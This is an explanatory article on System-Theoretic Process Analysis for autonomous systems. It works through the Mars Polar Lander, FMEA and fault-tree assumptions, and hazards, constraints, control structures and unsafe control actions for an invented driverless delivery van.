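# Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to autonomous systems: deriving hazardous scenarios and safety constraints, and the method's practical limits

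## Why STPA treats accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, ideally before they build anything, how a system could kill someone, damage property or fail at its job. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it, and the *STPA Handbook* that she wrote with John Thomas is the usual guide. Analysts using STPA examine the commands that people and programs give, and the conditions under which giving or not giving a command would be dangerous, whereas in most older methods they look for parts that might break.

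The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 illustrates why engineers wanted such a method. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), the lander slowed itself with the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and descent engines, and its software had to shut the engines off at touchdown to avoid damaging the craft. Very sensitive sensors on the legs supplied the touchdown signal, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not include it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. As a result, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up.

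No part of the lander had failed. The sensors picked up a vibration within their design limits and sent the signal to the computer as required. The computer shut down the engines as specified, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, explains that reviewers could overlook the problem because the hardware, software and sequence of operations each matched their design, and none showed any failure that engineers had defined in advance.

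The Handbook presents this explanation as settled, but the investigators were less certain. NASA's Mars Program Independent Assessment Team called the false touchdown signal the "most probable cause", based on extensive tests. The lander had sent no data during its descent, as the team's chairman, Thomas Young, acknowledged to Congress (*Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory also considered other causes plausible, including loss of control and ground too rough for the landing design, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. This uncertainty matters less for the argument about methods, because the flaw was in the design whether or not it destroyed the spacecraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* mentions its correction on a planned successor.

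### What FMEA and FTA assume

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker BYD write in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA) are the two most common tools for tracing how failures lead to accidents.

FMEA works upward from the parts of a system. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and records the causes, the effects on the system and the existing safeguards. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores to get its risk priority number. In a driverless delivery van, for example, a brake pressure sensor that reads zero might score 8, 3 and 4. Its risk priority number would be 96, so the team would deal with it before a failure whose number was 40.

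FTA works downward from an unwanted event, such as "the van does not stop at a red light". The analyst breaks the event into the combinations of failures that could produce it, and joins them with AND and OR gates. If the event needs failures A and B together, its probability is P(A) × P(B). If either one is enough, it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Suppose the van has two brake circuits, each of which fails on one journey in 10,000. The chance of losing both is one in 100 million if the failures are independent.

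Leveson and Thomas list the conditions that must hold before analysts can take a system apart, study the pieces and add up the results. Each part must operate independently and behave the same way alone as it does in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and examining interactions two at a time must be enough. Assigning probabilities also requires that failures occur at random. They grant that these conditions held, or came close enough, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build.

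One of their cases shows that even hardware failures may not be independent. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. Multiplying the probability of a battery fault by the probability of a smoke-system fault would have underestimated the chance of both happening together. A fault tree can represent a shared cause like this once somebody has thought of it, but it is much less helpful for identifying the cause in the first place.

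Software fits the assumptions even less well, because it does not wear out. A program in the same state with the same input produces the same error every time, and so does an identical copy on a backup computer. The error usually comes from a wrong or missing requirement. An analyst could still try to estimate how often the triggering input will occur, but would first have to identify that input. Anyone who had identified it for the lander could have fixed the program instead.

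Human decisions are also hard to represent in a fault tree, because people act on what they believe to be true. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would work as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. An analyst could enter this in a fault tree as "pilots apply forward thrust" and give it a probability, but the entry would omit the useful information about why high power seemed right to the pilots.

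### STAMP and the control loop

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen. STPA is an analysis method based on it. *Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Process STAMP Safety Modelling*, a study of an aircraft decompression, credits the model to a 2004 publication by Leveson. Engineers first used the underlying systems theory on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s, whose parts interacted in ways that were not obvious from the parts alone.

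STPA's central idea is that safety is an emergent property of a system, meaning that it arises from the way the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airlines that each choose their own routes and times. Even if every aircraft worked perfectly, there could be chaos if they all tried to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic control exists to keep them apart, which no single airline can do by itself.

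In STAMP, a loss occurs because nothing adequately enforced a constraint on the system's behaviour. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a lander's engines must keep firing until it is on the ground. A broken part is one way to violate a constraint, so the model also includes ordinary failures. In principle, an STPA should therefore find whatever FMEA and FTA find, but whether it does so in practice is an empirical question. Leveson and Thomas also define "control" broadly to include interlocks, backup parts, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture.

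This notion is so broad that almost any accident can be described afterward as "inadequate control", so the model is useful only if it directs analysts to particular places to look. The basic control loop provides that direction. It has five elements, which the lander can illustrate.

| Element | Meaning | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A person, program or organisation that issues commands to achieve a goal | The landing software |
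| Control action | A command from the controller | Shut down the descent engines |
| Controlled process | Whatever the command acts on | The engines and the descending craft |
| Feedback | Information that the controller receives about the process | The touchdown signal from the legs |
| Process model | What the controller believes about the process and its surroundings | "On the ground", when the craft was in the air |

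When the controller is a program, what it "believes" is shorthand for its process model, the stored values and built-in assumptions that its output depends on. A control algorithm chooses a command based on the current state of that model. In a human controller, a mental picture corresponds to the process model and a decision to the algorithm's choice of command.

In this analysis, the lander's control algorithm looks fine, because a spacecraft's engines should stop once it is on the ground. The problem began earlier, when vibration in the legs produced false feedback, which led to a false process model. Engineers could have intervened at each step, for example by having the software ignore the leg sensors until the legs had finished unfolding, or check the signal against the craft's altitude. Thomas notes that the same framework works with or without component failures. The diagram would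 be nearly the same if a broken sensor had sent the identical signal.

The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby set out four conditions for controlling anything: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out what state the process is in, and a model of it. An analyst can check each of these separately. Leveson and Thomas illustrate a failure of the third with a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although they were the same parts as in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best repair was to give the pilots the missing feedback, because stronger pedals or a reprimand would not have addressed the cause.

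STPA turns this way of thinking into a procedure with four steps:

1. The analysts define the system's boundary, the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to those losses, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. They draw a control structure, which shows the controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.
3. They go through the control actions and find the contexts in which giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it or giving it for the wrong duration would lead to a hazard.
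4. They work out why a controller might do any of these things, and why a safe command might have no effect.

### When software takes over the decisions

In an autonomous system, broadly defined, software makes operating decisions that a person would otherwise make. Examples include driverless vehicles, mobile robots, drones and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting on data and on other programs. The controlled process can be virtual as well as physical. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) gives the example of Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map.

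Autonomous systems usually still include people. Thomas's control structure for a driverless test car has Baidu's Apollo driving software at the center, but it also has two safety drivers, an emergency stop and a separate monitor. The control structure in Airbus' *Hazard Analysis of Aircraft Inspection* (2025), for a drone that inspects aircraft, includes commands for flying the drone manually as well as commands to its motors. Using one notation for human and software controllers is useful because analysts can ask the same questions after a design team moves a decision from a driver to a program, including what the remaining people will know and when.

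Moving control from a human driver to software also makes requirements more important. A human driver who meets a mattress in the road will cope somehow, even without a specification for that situation. When software is driving, somebody has to specify the behaviour, train it into the system or rule the situation out, and an omission can cause harm even when every part works. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, for instance because a vehicle cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. It points to machine learning as an area where these hazards matter. New technology also tends to lack the record of past failures needed to estimate failure rates. This weakens any method that depends on those rates, but basic STPA does not need them.

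### Where STPA stands in current guidance

In the car industry, ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. The bibliography of the current edition of ISO 21448, from June 2022, lists the *STPA Handbook* and several papers that apply STPA to automated vehicles. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was at the working-draft stage in July 2026 and is still far from publication.

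SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published documents about STPA itself. Its recommended practice J3187 first came out in February 2022 as guidance for cars. The current edition, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), applies to any industry, and its appendix, *STPA and Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2023), connects STPA to the subject of ISO 21448. J3187 describes how to carry out an STPA. J3307, a standard for all industries published in March 2025, specifies what an STPA must contain, so that a contract or a regulator can refer to it.

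SAE published its recommended practice on STPA before its standard, J3307, partly by accident. The task force set out in 2018 to write a standard, but found that it had misunderstood what SAE means by "standard" and published its material as a recommended practice first, according to its chairman (Vernacchia, 2025, *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*). When a committee member objected that J3307 should not be a standard either, the task force could reply that it had modelled the document on SAE's existing standard for FMEA.

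Aviation has been slower. Makers of civil aircraft follow two SAE practices, ARP4754B for development (SAE International, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, 2023) and ARP4761A for safety assessment. A draft called AIR6913 would explain how to use STPA alongside them. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reports that the draft failed its ballot in the committee that writes both practices. Of the 80 members who voted, 48 (60%) approved, short of the 75% the draft needed. All 32 who disapproved offered wording they could accept, so the dispute may have been more about the text than about the method.

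Some regulators' specialists are more enthusiastic. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), along with experts from other aviation bodies and NASA, tried the method on real systems. The participants wanted STPA in safety assessments and thought it especially useful as autonomy increases. Thomas co-wrote the Handbook, which is a reason for some caution, and the report is not FAA policy. When it came out, the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA, and its staff had no sufficiently specific criteria for judging one.

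## Hazards, system-level constraints and the control structure

In the first two steps of an STPA, analysts decide what they want to prevent and identify who or what could prevent it. An invented example is a driverless van that delivers parcels in a city and carries no people. Its driving computer follows a planned route and can brake or pull over. A remote operator watches the van and can order it to stop.

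### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as involving something that stakeholders value. It can be any outcome stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, a failed mission or a leak of private data. To find the losses, analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each values and write down what losing it would mean. The description of a loss leaves out parts and causes, so "brake failure" cannot be a loss.

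The van has two losses:

- L-1: a person dies or suffers an injury
- L-2: the van, or something outside it, suffers damage

The van's owners could have counted late deliveries as a loss. They decide not to, and they record the decision, as the Handbook recommends. As a result, the analysts will have no reason to flag a van that stops far too often, as long as it stops in harmless places.

A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions in it, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes it slightly more loosely, as a state in which a loss can occur under some conditions. Under either definition, a hazard need not always cause harm, but there must be circumstances in which it would.

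To apply the definition, analysts have to decide where the system ends. The most useful boundary encloses the parts that the designers have some control over. If a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a city, people may die. Engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. In aviation, the hazard is the weather's effect on the aircraft rather than the weather itself, because designers can keep the aircraft away from storms or build it to withstand them. For the van, the system includes the vehicle, its driving computer, the operator and the connection between them. Pedestrians, other traffic and the weather are outside it.

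A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. Being in flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft must fly to be useful. An aircraft must also slow down after landing, so being unable to do so is a hazard.

| Statement about the van | What it describes |
|---|---|
| The van hits a cyclist, who breaks an arm | A loss |
| The van is closer to a cyclist than the minimum distance | A hazard |
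| The driving computer mistakes the cyclist for a shadow | A cause of a hazard |
| The brake fluid leaks out | A component failure, which may cause a hazard |
| The road is icy | A condition of the surroundings |
| The van is moving | Normal operation |

The Handbook excludes causes from hazards so that analysts do not narrow their search too early. A team that listed "the brakes fail" as a hazard would look for faults in the brakes. But the van could also hit a cyclist because the brakes worked and the driving computer never applied them. Similarly, a list of technical failures might not include a crew flying a sound aircraft into a mountain.

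This vocabulary can confuse engineers from other fields. Berger (2024) warns in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, that machine-safety specialists are used to calling physical dangers such as crushing or cutting "hazards".

The Handbook also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since "the van is in an unsafe state" is circular. Its own hazards for cars come close to the same problem by using "safe distance", which cannot be tested until someone specifies a figure. The van's hazard therefore refers to a minimum distance, which its designers would have to set for different speeds and types of road user.

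The Handbook suggests combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because reviewers struggle to see what is missing from a long list. This is a rule of thumb, and analysts can add detail later by splitting hazards into sub-hazards.

### Turning hazards into constraints

A system-level constraint is a condition or behaviour that must be met to prevent a hazard. Analysts usually derive it by inverting the hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation in flight, the constraint is that aircraft must maintain that separation. Using the Handbook's templates, analysts describe a hazard by listing the system, the condition to avoid and the losses that could follow, and a constraint by listing the system, the condition that must hold and the hazards this prevents.

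Another template, "If the hazard occurs, then...", states what must happen to prevent or reduce the loss if prevention of the hazard fails. For example, if aircraft come too close together, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses both kinds of constraint.

The van's three hazards are adapted from the Handbook's list for cars. That list also has a hazard about harm to occupants, which does not apply to a van without occupants.

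| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The van is closer to a person, vehicle or object than the minimum distance | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: The van must keep at least the minimum distance from people, vehicles and objects |
| H-2: The van stops where other traffic may be unable to avoid it, such as on a level crossing | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: The van must not stop where other traffic may be unable to avoid it |
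| H-3: The van exceeds the speed, or the braking or cornering forces, that the road surface allows | L-1, L-2 | SC-3: The van must stay within the speed and forces that the road surface allows |

H-2 also needs a constraint that applies if the hazard occurs. Under SC-4, if the van stops in such a place, the system must detect this and either move the van or ensure that traffic is warned.

SC-4 does not specify whether the computer, the operator or a new device should do this. The Handbook calls for leaving the solution open at this stage because a team that writes "install a collision avoidance system" may overlook a better one.

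Constraints can also conflict. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the van on a level crossing, SC-1 requires the van to brake and SC-2 requires it to keep moving. Listing the constraints reveals this conflict but does not resolve it, so the designers must decide what the van should do.

Inverting a hazard is also a good way to check its wording. One of Berger's hazards, for an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site, is that the machine moves when people are nearby. The strict inverse is that the machine must not move when people are nearby, which is workable on a site with restricted access but would make a delivery van unusable. Berger's constraint is instead that the machine's movement must not cause a "safety risk" to people nearby. This allows the machine to operate, but someone still has to define what counts as a risk.

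For a large system, analysts may refine each hazard by asking what the system would have to control to prevent it. The Handbook's example is an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground. Preventing this means controlling deceleration, acceleration and steering, which gives ten sub-hazards, including insufficient deceleration on landing. The constraint for that sub-hazard states how soon and how hard the aircraft must slow down, with the figures left blank until the designers know them. For the van, H-1 could be split into slowing too little for something ahead, steering towards something alongside, and moving off while a customer is still taking out a parcel.

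### The worst-case principle

An engineer might object that H-2 hardly matters, because the van's map shows every level crossing and few trains run at the times when it makes deliveries. In STPA the hazard stays on the list anyway. The reasoning, which the Handbook spreads over several passages, goes roughly like this:

1. Designers control the system but not its surroundings, so they cannot decide whether a train is coming.
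2. If a state would lead to a loss in some surroundings, it is still dangerous on the days when nothing happens.
3. A safeguard may fail, may be too weak or may not suit the situation.
4. Even with a safeguard that works, engineers would rather not have the system enter the state at all.
5. Early in a project, the safeguards do not exist yet and nobody can know how likely the harm is.

Therefore a hazard counts even if there are safeguards against it and harm is unlikely.

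The Handbook supports the points about safeguards with the example of an aircraft's automatic brake. If the automatic brake does not engage on landing, the pilots can use a second braking system, but this backup does not make it acceptable to design an automatic brake that fails to engage.

"Worst case" needs limits, or every state would be a hazard. For example, a lorry could hit the van while it is properly parked. Being properly parked is still not a hazard, because a hazard must be a state the designers never want, and they do want the van to park.

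The analysts' assumptions also limit the analysis. Berger adds an initial sub-step in which the team lists the system's operating conditions. Her machine works outdoors in Finland, but to keep the example small she assumes daylight and ignores Nordic weather. Her worst case therefore covers only daylight and reasonable weather. That is acceptable if the real machine operates only in those conditions, or if the team later extends the analysis.

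The main objection to the principle is that it hides differences in risk. Berger complains that an STPA can produce hundreds or thousands of results that all look equally important, because the method has no built-in way to rank them. The Handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they link to. This does not help with the van, whose three hazards all link to both losses, or with the Handbook's car example, where the same is true.

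In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson concedes that worst-case analysis rates every event as severe when the consequences are uncertain. She argues that teams should still judge likelihood, but only once they know how the hazard could occur. People asked for an early estimate tend to treat an event as unlikely if they cannot quickly think of a way for it to happen.

She gives two cases from defence projects. The official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and the loss of communications as relatively unlikely. STPA found realistic ways that every failure dismissed as improbable could happen. Lost communications had played a part in a 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two Black Hawks. In the other case, a navy relied on the official assessment of a new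 vessel, ignored the STPA, and put the vessel into service. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, in a way that sounded like one of the STPA scenarios.

Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from her own group's work. The collision proves little by itself, because improbable events sometimes happen. The Black Hawk comparison is better evidence because it identifies causes that the official estimate left out.

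She proposes rating hazards instead of individual failures. A hazard's severity would come from the losses it links to, and its likelihood from the causes STPA has found and the strength of the controls available against them. Her 2026 paper goes further and defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, without using failure probabilities. According to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025), the industry standard, J3307, covers STPA and risk estimation in an appendix, separately from the four steps.

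Berger describes a more numerical remedy, a version of the risk priority number from FMEA. The team rates each unsafe command from 1 to 5 for severity, for how quickly it would lead to a loss, and for how poorly the team understands it, then multiplies the three ratings. An order to stop the van on a level crossing might score 5, 3 and 2, which gives 30. The team may drop commands with low scores, and looks for the causes of the rest. For each cause, it multiplies the command's score by ratings for the cause's likelihood and for how poorly the team understands it. A cause rated 2 and 3 would raise the score to 180.

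This scheme considers likelihood only at the end, so a command with severe consequences cannot be dropped early merely because it is rare. The scheme's arithmetic is less sound. Leveson criticises risk matrices because ordinal ratings do not support sophisticated calculations, and the same criticism applies here, since a severity of 4 is not twice a severity of 2. Berger also found that the scheme moved the work to estimating ratings without reducing it. Teams can therefore rank STPA results only after doing much of the analysis, and the ranking will depend on judgement.

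### Building the van's control structure

System-level constraints specify what the system must do, but not which part must do it. Analysts work that out using the control structure, a diagram in which controllers with more authority sit higher, commands point down and feedback points up. An analysis can start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

The van's diagram starts with three boxes, with the remote operator at the top, the driving computer in the middle, and the brakes, steering and motor at the bottom.

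The analysts then divide the constraints into responsibilities for each controller, so that all the constraints hold if every controller fulfils its own. The responsibilities determine which control actions each controller needs and what information its process model must contain. From the process model, the analysts can work out what feedback the controller needs. The Handbook gives the example of an aircraft's brake controller, which is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid. Its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and measurements of wheel speed can provide that feedback.

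| Controller and responsibility | Control action | Process model | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving computer, R-1: slow down or stop when something is in the way (SC-1) | Brake | Where objects are and how fast the van is approaching them | Cameras, distance sensors, wheel speed |
| Driving computer, R-2: leave the road at a suitable place when the van cannot continue (SC-2) | Pull over | Where the van is and where it could stop | Position, map, view to the side and rear |
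| Driving computer, R-3: adapt speed and manoeuvres to the road surface (SC-3) | Brake | How much grip the tyres have | Wheel slip, outside temperature |
| Driving computer, R-4: stop when the operator orders it (SC-1, SC-2, SC-3) | Brake or pull over | Whether a stop order is in force | The order from the operator |
| Remote operator, R-5: intervene when the driving computer is not keeping to the constraints (SC-1, SC-2, SC-3) | Order a stop | What is around the van and what the computer is doing | Live video, speed, position, the computer's mode and fault reports |

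The Handbook advises reviewers to look for gaps in the responsibilities, and even this small table has one. No row covers SC-4, so nobody is responsible for dealing with a van that has stopped on a level crossing. The designers might give the operator a sixth responsibility, R-6, to notice this and call the railway. The operator would then need to know that the van had stopped, exactly where it was, and whom to call.

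R-5 raises a harder problem because the driving computer can report only the faults it detects. If it misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow, it will report no fault. The operator therefore needs information that the computer has not interpreted, such as plain video. At 30 km/h the van travels about 8 metres per second, so if the video arrives one second late and the operator takes two seconds to react, the van will have gone 25 metres before the order leaves the office. The operator can help when a van is behaving strangely, but would react too late to help if a child ran into the road.

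The designers also have to choose a route for the stop order. In the example, it goes to the driving computer, which decides whether to brake on the spot or pull over. The Handbook notes that a clear chain of command makes responsibilities plainer, but slows the top controller down and makes it dependent on the one in the middle. If the van's computer freezes, a stop order will have no effect. A direct line from the operator to the brakes would solve this, much as pilots can bypass an automatic brake in an emergency. But it could also halt the van on a level crossing, because the computer would no longer choose where to stop. The example keeps the chain of command, and the later steps examine its weakness.

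The direction of control is not always obvious. A pilot who declares an emergency prompts air traffic controllers to respond but does not control them. For Leveson and Thomas, control means making purposeful decisions to reach a goal, usually with authority over the other party and some supervision of it. If the van's computer sends the operator a request for help, the request is feedback, even though the operator has to react. Confusing control with feedback usually does little damage, because the last step of the analysis examines missing and late feedback and would reveal much the same problems.

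### What the diagram is not

People who are used to engineering drawings may assume that a control structure shows more physical detail than it does. The arrow from the operator to the van's computer represents an order to stop. It does not show the button, the office network, the phone mast or the receiver in the van, and the designers may not have chosen any of these yet. The Handbook recommends starting the analysis before they choose, so that it can influence their choice. For the same reason, a label should describe the information, such as "stop order", not the medium, such as "data packet".

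A control structure cannot be run like a simulation. The onboard safety sensors on Berger's machine detect a person at up to 4 metres, but the machine needs about 15 metres to stop from full speed on dry asphalt. It also has lidar and radar, and Berger assumes that it can stop within the distance it can observe. The diagram would look the same if that assumption were false, so someone has to ask whether the feedback arrives in time and check the answer with calculations or tests.

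An arrow for a command in the control structure means only that the design includes a way to send it, not that it will be followed. The connection may drop, the computer may not act on the command, or the operator may be looking at another screen. Sometimes it is better not to follow a command, as when a pilot refuses an instruction that would cause a collision.

The Handbook acknowledges that control structures also do not usually capture the distance between parts or the spread of fire. If the van's battery sits next to its brake lines, a fire could disable both, but the diagram would not show how close they are, so analysts still need the ordinary drawings.

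### Splitting the driving computer into three

The driving computer makes very different kinds of decision, even though it is convenient to treat it as one box. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues use three controllers to represent a highway pilot, a system that drives the car itself but needs a person ready to take over. They take this three-way division from SAE's document on levels of driving automation.

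The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip. A passenger may ask for a destination, but the controller must refuse one that it cannot guarantee to reach safely. It reviews this decision throughout the trip, and may ask the person to take over or end the trip in a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The tactical controller plans manoeuvres and produces a path for the car to follow. The operational controller steers, accelerates and brakes to stay as close to the path as possible, but is not responsible for whether the path is safe.

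Because of the split, each controller has fewer ways to go wrong, and analysts can examine each one separately. In the van, the strategic controller would decide to end a trip, the tactical controller would choose a lay-by, and the operational controller would steer into it.

A problem can go unhandled when neither of two adjacent levels is responsible for it. Suppose the tactical controller plans a path around a bend that turns out to be icy. The operational controller follows the path as well as it can, and the van slides. Each controller has done its own job, so the operational controller must also be responsible for reporting that it cannot hold the path, and the tactical controller for acting on the report. Similarly, the tactical controller must report to the strategic controller whether there is anywhere to stop ahead. A three-level diagram is useful mainly if the analysts take as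 much care over this upward feedback as over the commands.

Yang and colleagues also include the road and other traffic in the controlled process, whereas some other analysts treat them as an input. They point out that a car influences other drivers with its lights, horn and signals, and will do so more as vehicles begin to exchange messages. Including traffic makes it easier to analyse how the car and other drivers react to each other. However, it could also blur the line between what the designers control and what they do not, and the definition of a hazard depends on that line. The van can signal to a cyclist but cannot command one, so its hazards should still describe what the van does.

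The published results do not yet show how well the split works. Yang and colleagues found 13 system-level hazards, slightly more than the Handbook recommends, and 24 control flows. The count covers only the strategic and operational controllers, although they consider the tactical controller the most critical for safety. They also attribute their ten sample unsafe actions to the driving system as a whole rather than to one of the three levels.

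### Volvo's automated quarry

Volvo's quarry project has more controllers than the van, which has one operator and one computer in a clear order of authority. In the quarry, a fleet of driverless HX haulers carries crushed rock from one crusher to another, and people drive the excavator and wheel loader that work alongside them. A fleet control system gives the haulers their missions and manages traffic, while a site operator monitors the quarry from a control room. A remote operator can take over a single hauler, for instance to start it in the morning or remove it for repair.

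In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat apply STPA to this remote control. They list two losses (harm to people and damage to equipment) and four hazards: a hauler may fail to keep a safe distance from people, enter a dangerous area, squeeze someone, or lack sufficient ability to slow down and stop. Squeezing someone is the traditional kind of hazard that Berger warns about, and it overlaps with failing to keep a safe distance.

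Their control structure centres on a handover:

1. The remote operator asks fleet control for a particular hauler.
2. Fleet control grants or rejects the request.
3. If it grants the request, it sends the hauler an "approve checkout" message, which switches the machine to remote control.
4. The remote operator drives the hauler and later gives it back.
5. Fleet control sends the hauler a "take control back" message, and the machine follows fleet control again.

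A software fault or a transmission error could trigger an "approve checkout" message that nobody requested. The hauler would then switch to remote control and might keep moving with no controller connected. Baumgart and Punnekkat found this scenario by examining that one message, and counted 15 unsafe control actions in a first session.

However, they see it as a drawback that the diagram does not show the state of each machine, because analysts may not notice when two systems have different information about the site. *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS*, a companion paper by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, gives the example of a hauler in repair mode that might stop reporting its position while other systems still rely on it. The systems in the quarry also have separate owners, managers and software updates, so no single controller has complete information.

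STPA can find some dangers that arise from a combination of actions or changes of state. The Handbook lets analysts include the states of controllers and earlier actions in describing when a command is unsafe, and it warns about poor coordination between parallel controllers. Baumgart and Punnekkat therefore go too far when they conclude that STPA cannot find such dangers because it takes one control action at a time. But the basic method does not take analysts through all the combinations, and there can be a great many. For example, ten haulers with four modes each have more than a million joint states.

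Baumgart and Punnekkat therefore propose adding a formal model of the states, such as a Petri net. A Petri net is a kind of diagram that a computer can use to trace how a system moves from one combination of states to another. Such a model could reveal systems with conflicting information about who is in control, systems that wait for each other forever, and situations from which a machine cannot reach a safe state. The control structure would still be useful for deciding which systems and messages to include in the model.

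The companion paper deals with the diagram itself. The team had started with every item in the engineers' blueprints, which made the control structure too complicated to analyse with reasonable effort. The blueprints also omitted some signals that mattered, such as a manager's wave of the hand. The team settled on three rules:

- Give each machine or system one box and do not show its insides.
- Describe how people will use the site before drawing the diagram, and take the signals from those descriptions.
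- Check separately for signals that change at the same time.

The last check pointed to possible trouble when two parties try to change the state of the same machine at once.

The van could have a small version of this problem. Suppose the driving computer restarts and loses its record of a stop order. The operator still believes the order is in force and tells a mechanic it is safe to stand in front of the van. To prevent this, the designers could have the computer continuously report whether it is holding the van under a stop order, and require a new command from the operator before the van moves again.

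## Unsafe control actions and the constraints drawn from them

In the third step of an STPA, analysts check the commands in the control structure for unsafe control actions (UCAs). Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment.

The definition of an unsafe control action includes a context because few commands are unsafe in every situation. Engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were always unsafe. An aircraft's automatic brakes have to engage after landing, but engaging them during take-off could keep the aircraft from gaining enough speed.

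A UCA has five parts. One for the delivery van might read: "The driving computer provides 'pull over' while a cyclist is beside the van [H-1]."

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source: the controller that can give the command | The driving computer |
| Type: how the command is unsafe | Provides |
| Control action: the command itself | "Pull over" |
| Context: the conditions that make it unsafe | While a cyclist is beside the van |
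| Link to hazards | H-1, the van is closer than the minimum distance |

Linking UCAs to hazards also helps check the first step. If analysts find a UCA that worries them but leads to none of their hazards, they may have missed a hazard. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, links UCAs directly to losses and describes this as a departure from the standard method. This would work poorly for the van, because almost every UCA would link to L-1, a death or injury, and the designers would not learn which state of the van they had to prevent.

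Beginners often write the result where the context should be, as in "the driving computer provides 'pull over', resulting in a collision". Designers cannot forbid pulling over altogether, and they cannot work out from this entry when to forbid it.

### The true condition and the controller's belief

The context must describe the actual situation, not the controller's belief about it. "While a cyclist is beside the van" is a correct context, but "when the computer wrongly registers the lane as empty" is not, because that error is one possible cause of the UCA, and analysts look for causes in the fourth step. A team that starts from the error will ask only why the computer missed the cyclist, even though the computer might have detected the cyclist but left too little room, or given priority to the operator's stop order.

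*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) analyses a car that can swerve or drift around an obstacle, and it words one UCA in two ways. Its table has an entry for the car failing to swerve "when truck blocks roadway", which is the actual condition. Its summary of the same UCA uses "when hazard is detected" instead. Under the second wording, failing to swerve would not be unsafe if the car never detected the truck.

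The context can still include the controller's own condition if that condition is a fact. For example, mud on the van's camera makes its images unreliable whether or not the computer has detected the mud.

### The four types

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

1. The controller does not give the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
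3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The second type includes commands given in the wrong amount or direction. These errors matter for any command with a setting, such as braking force. An automatic brake may act after landing, as it should, but too weakly to stop the aircraft on the runway. It may also brake harder on one side than the other and turn the aircraft.

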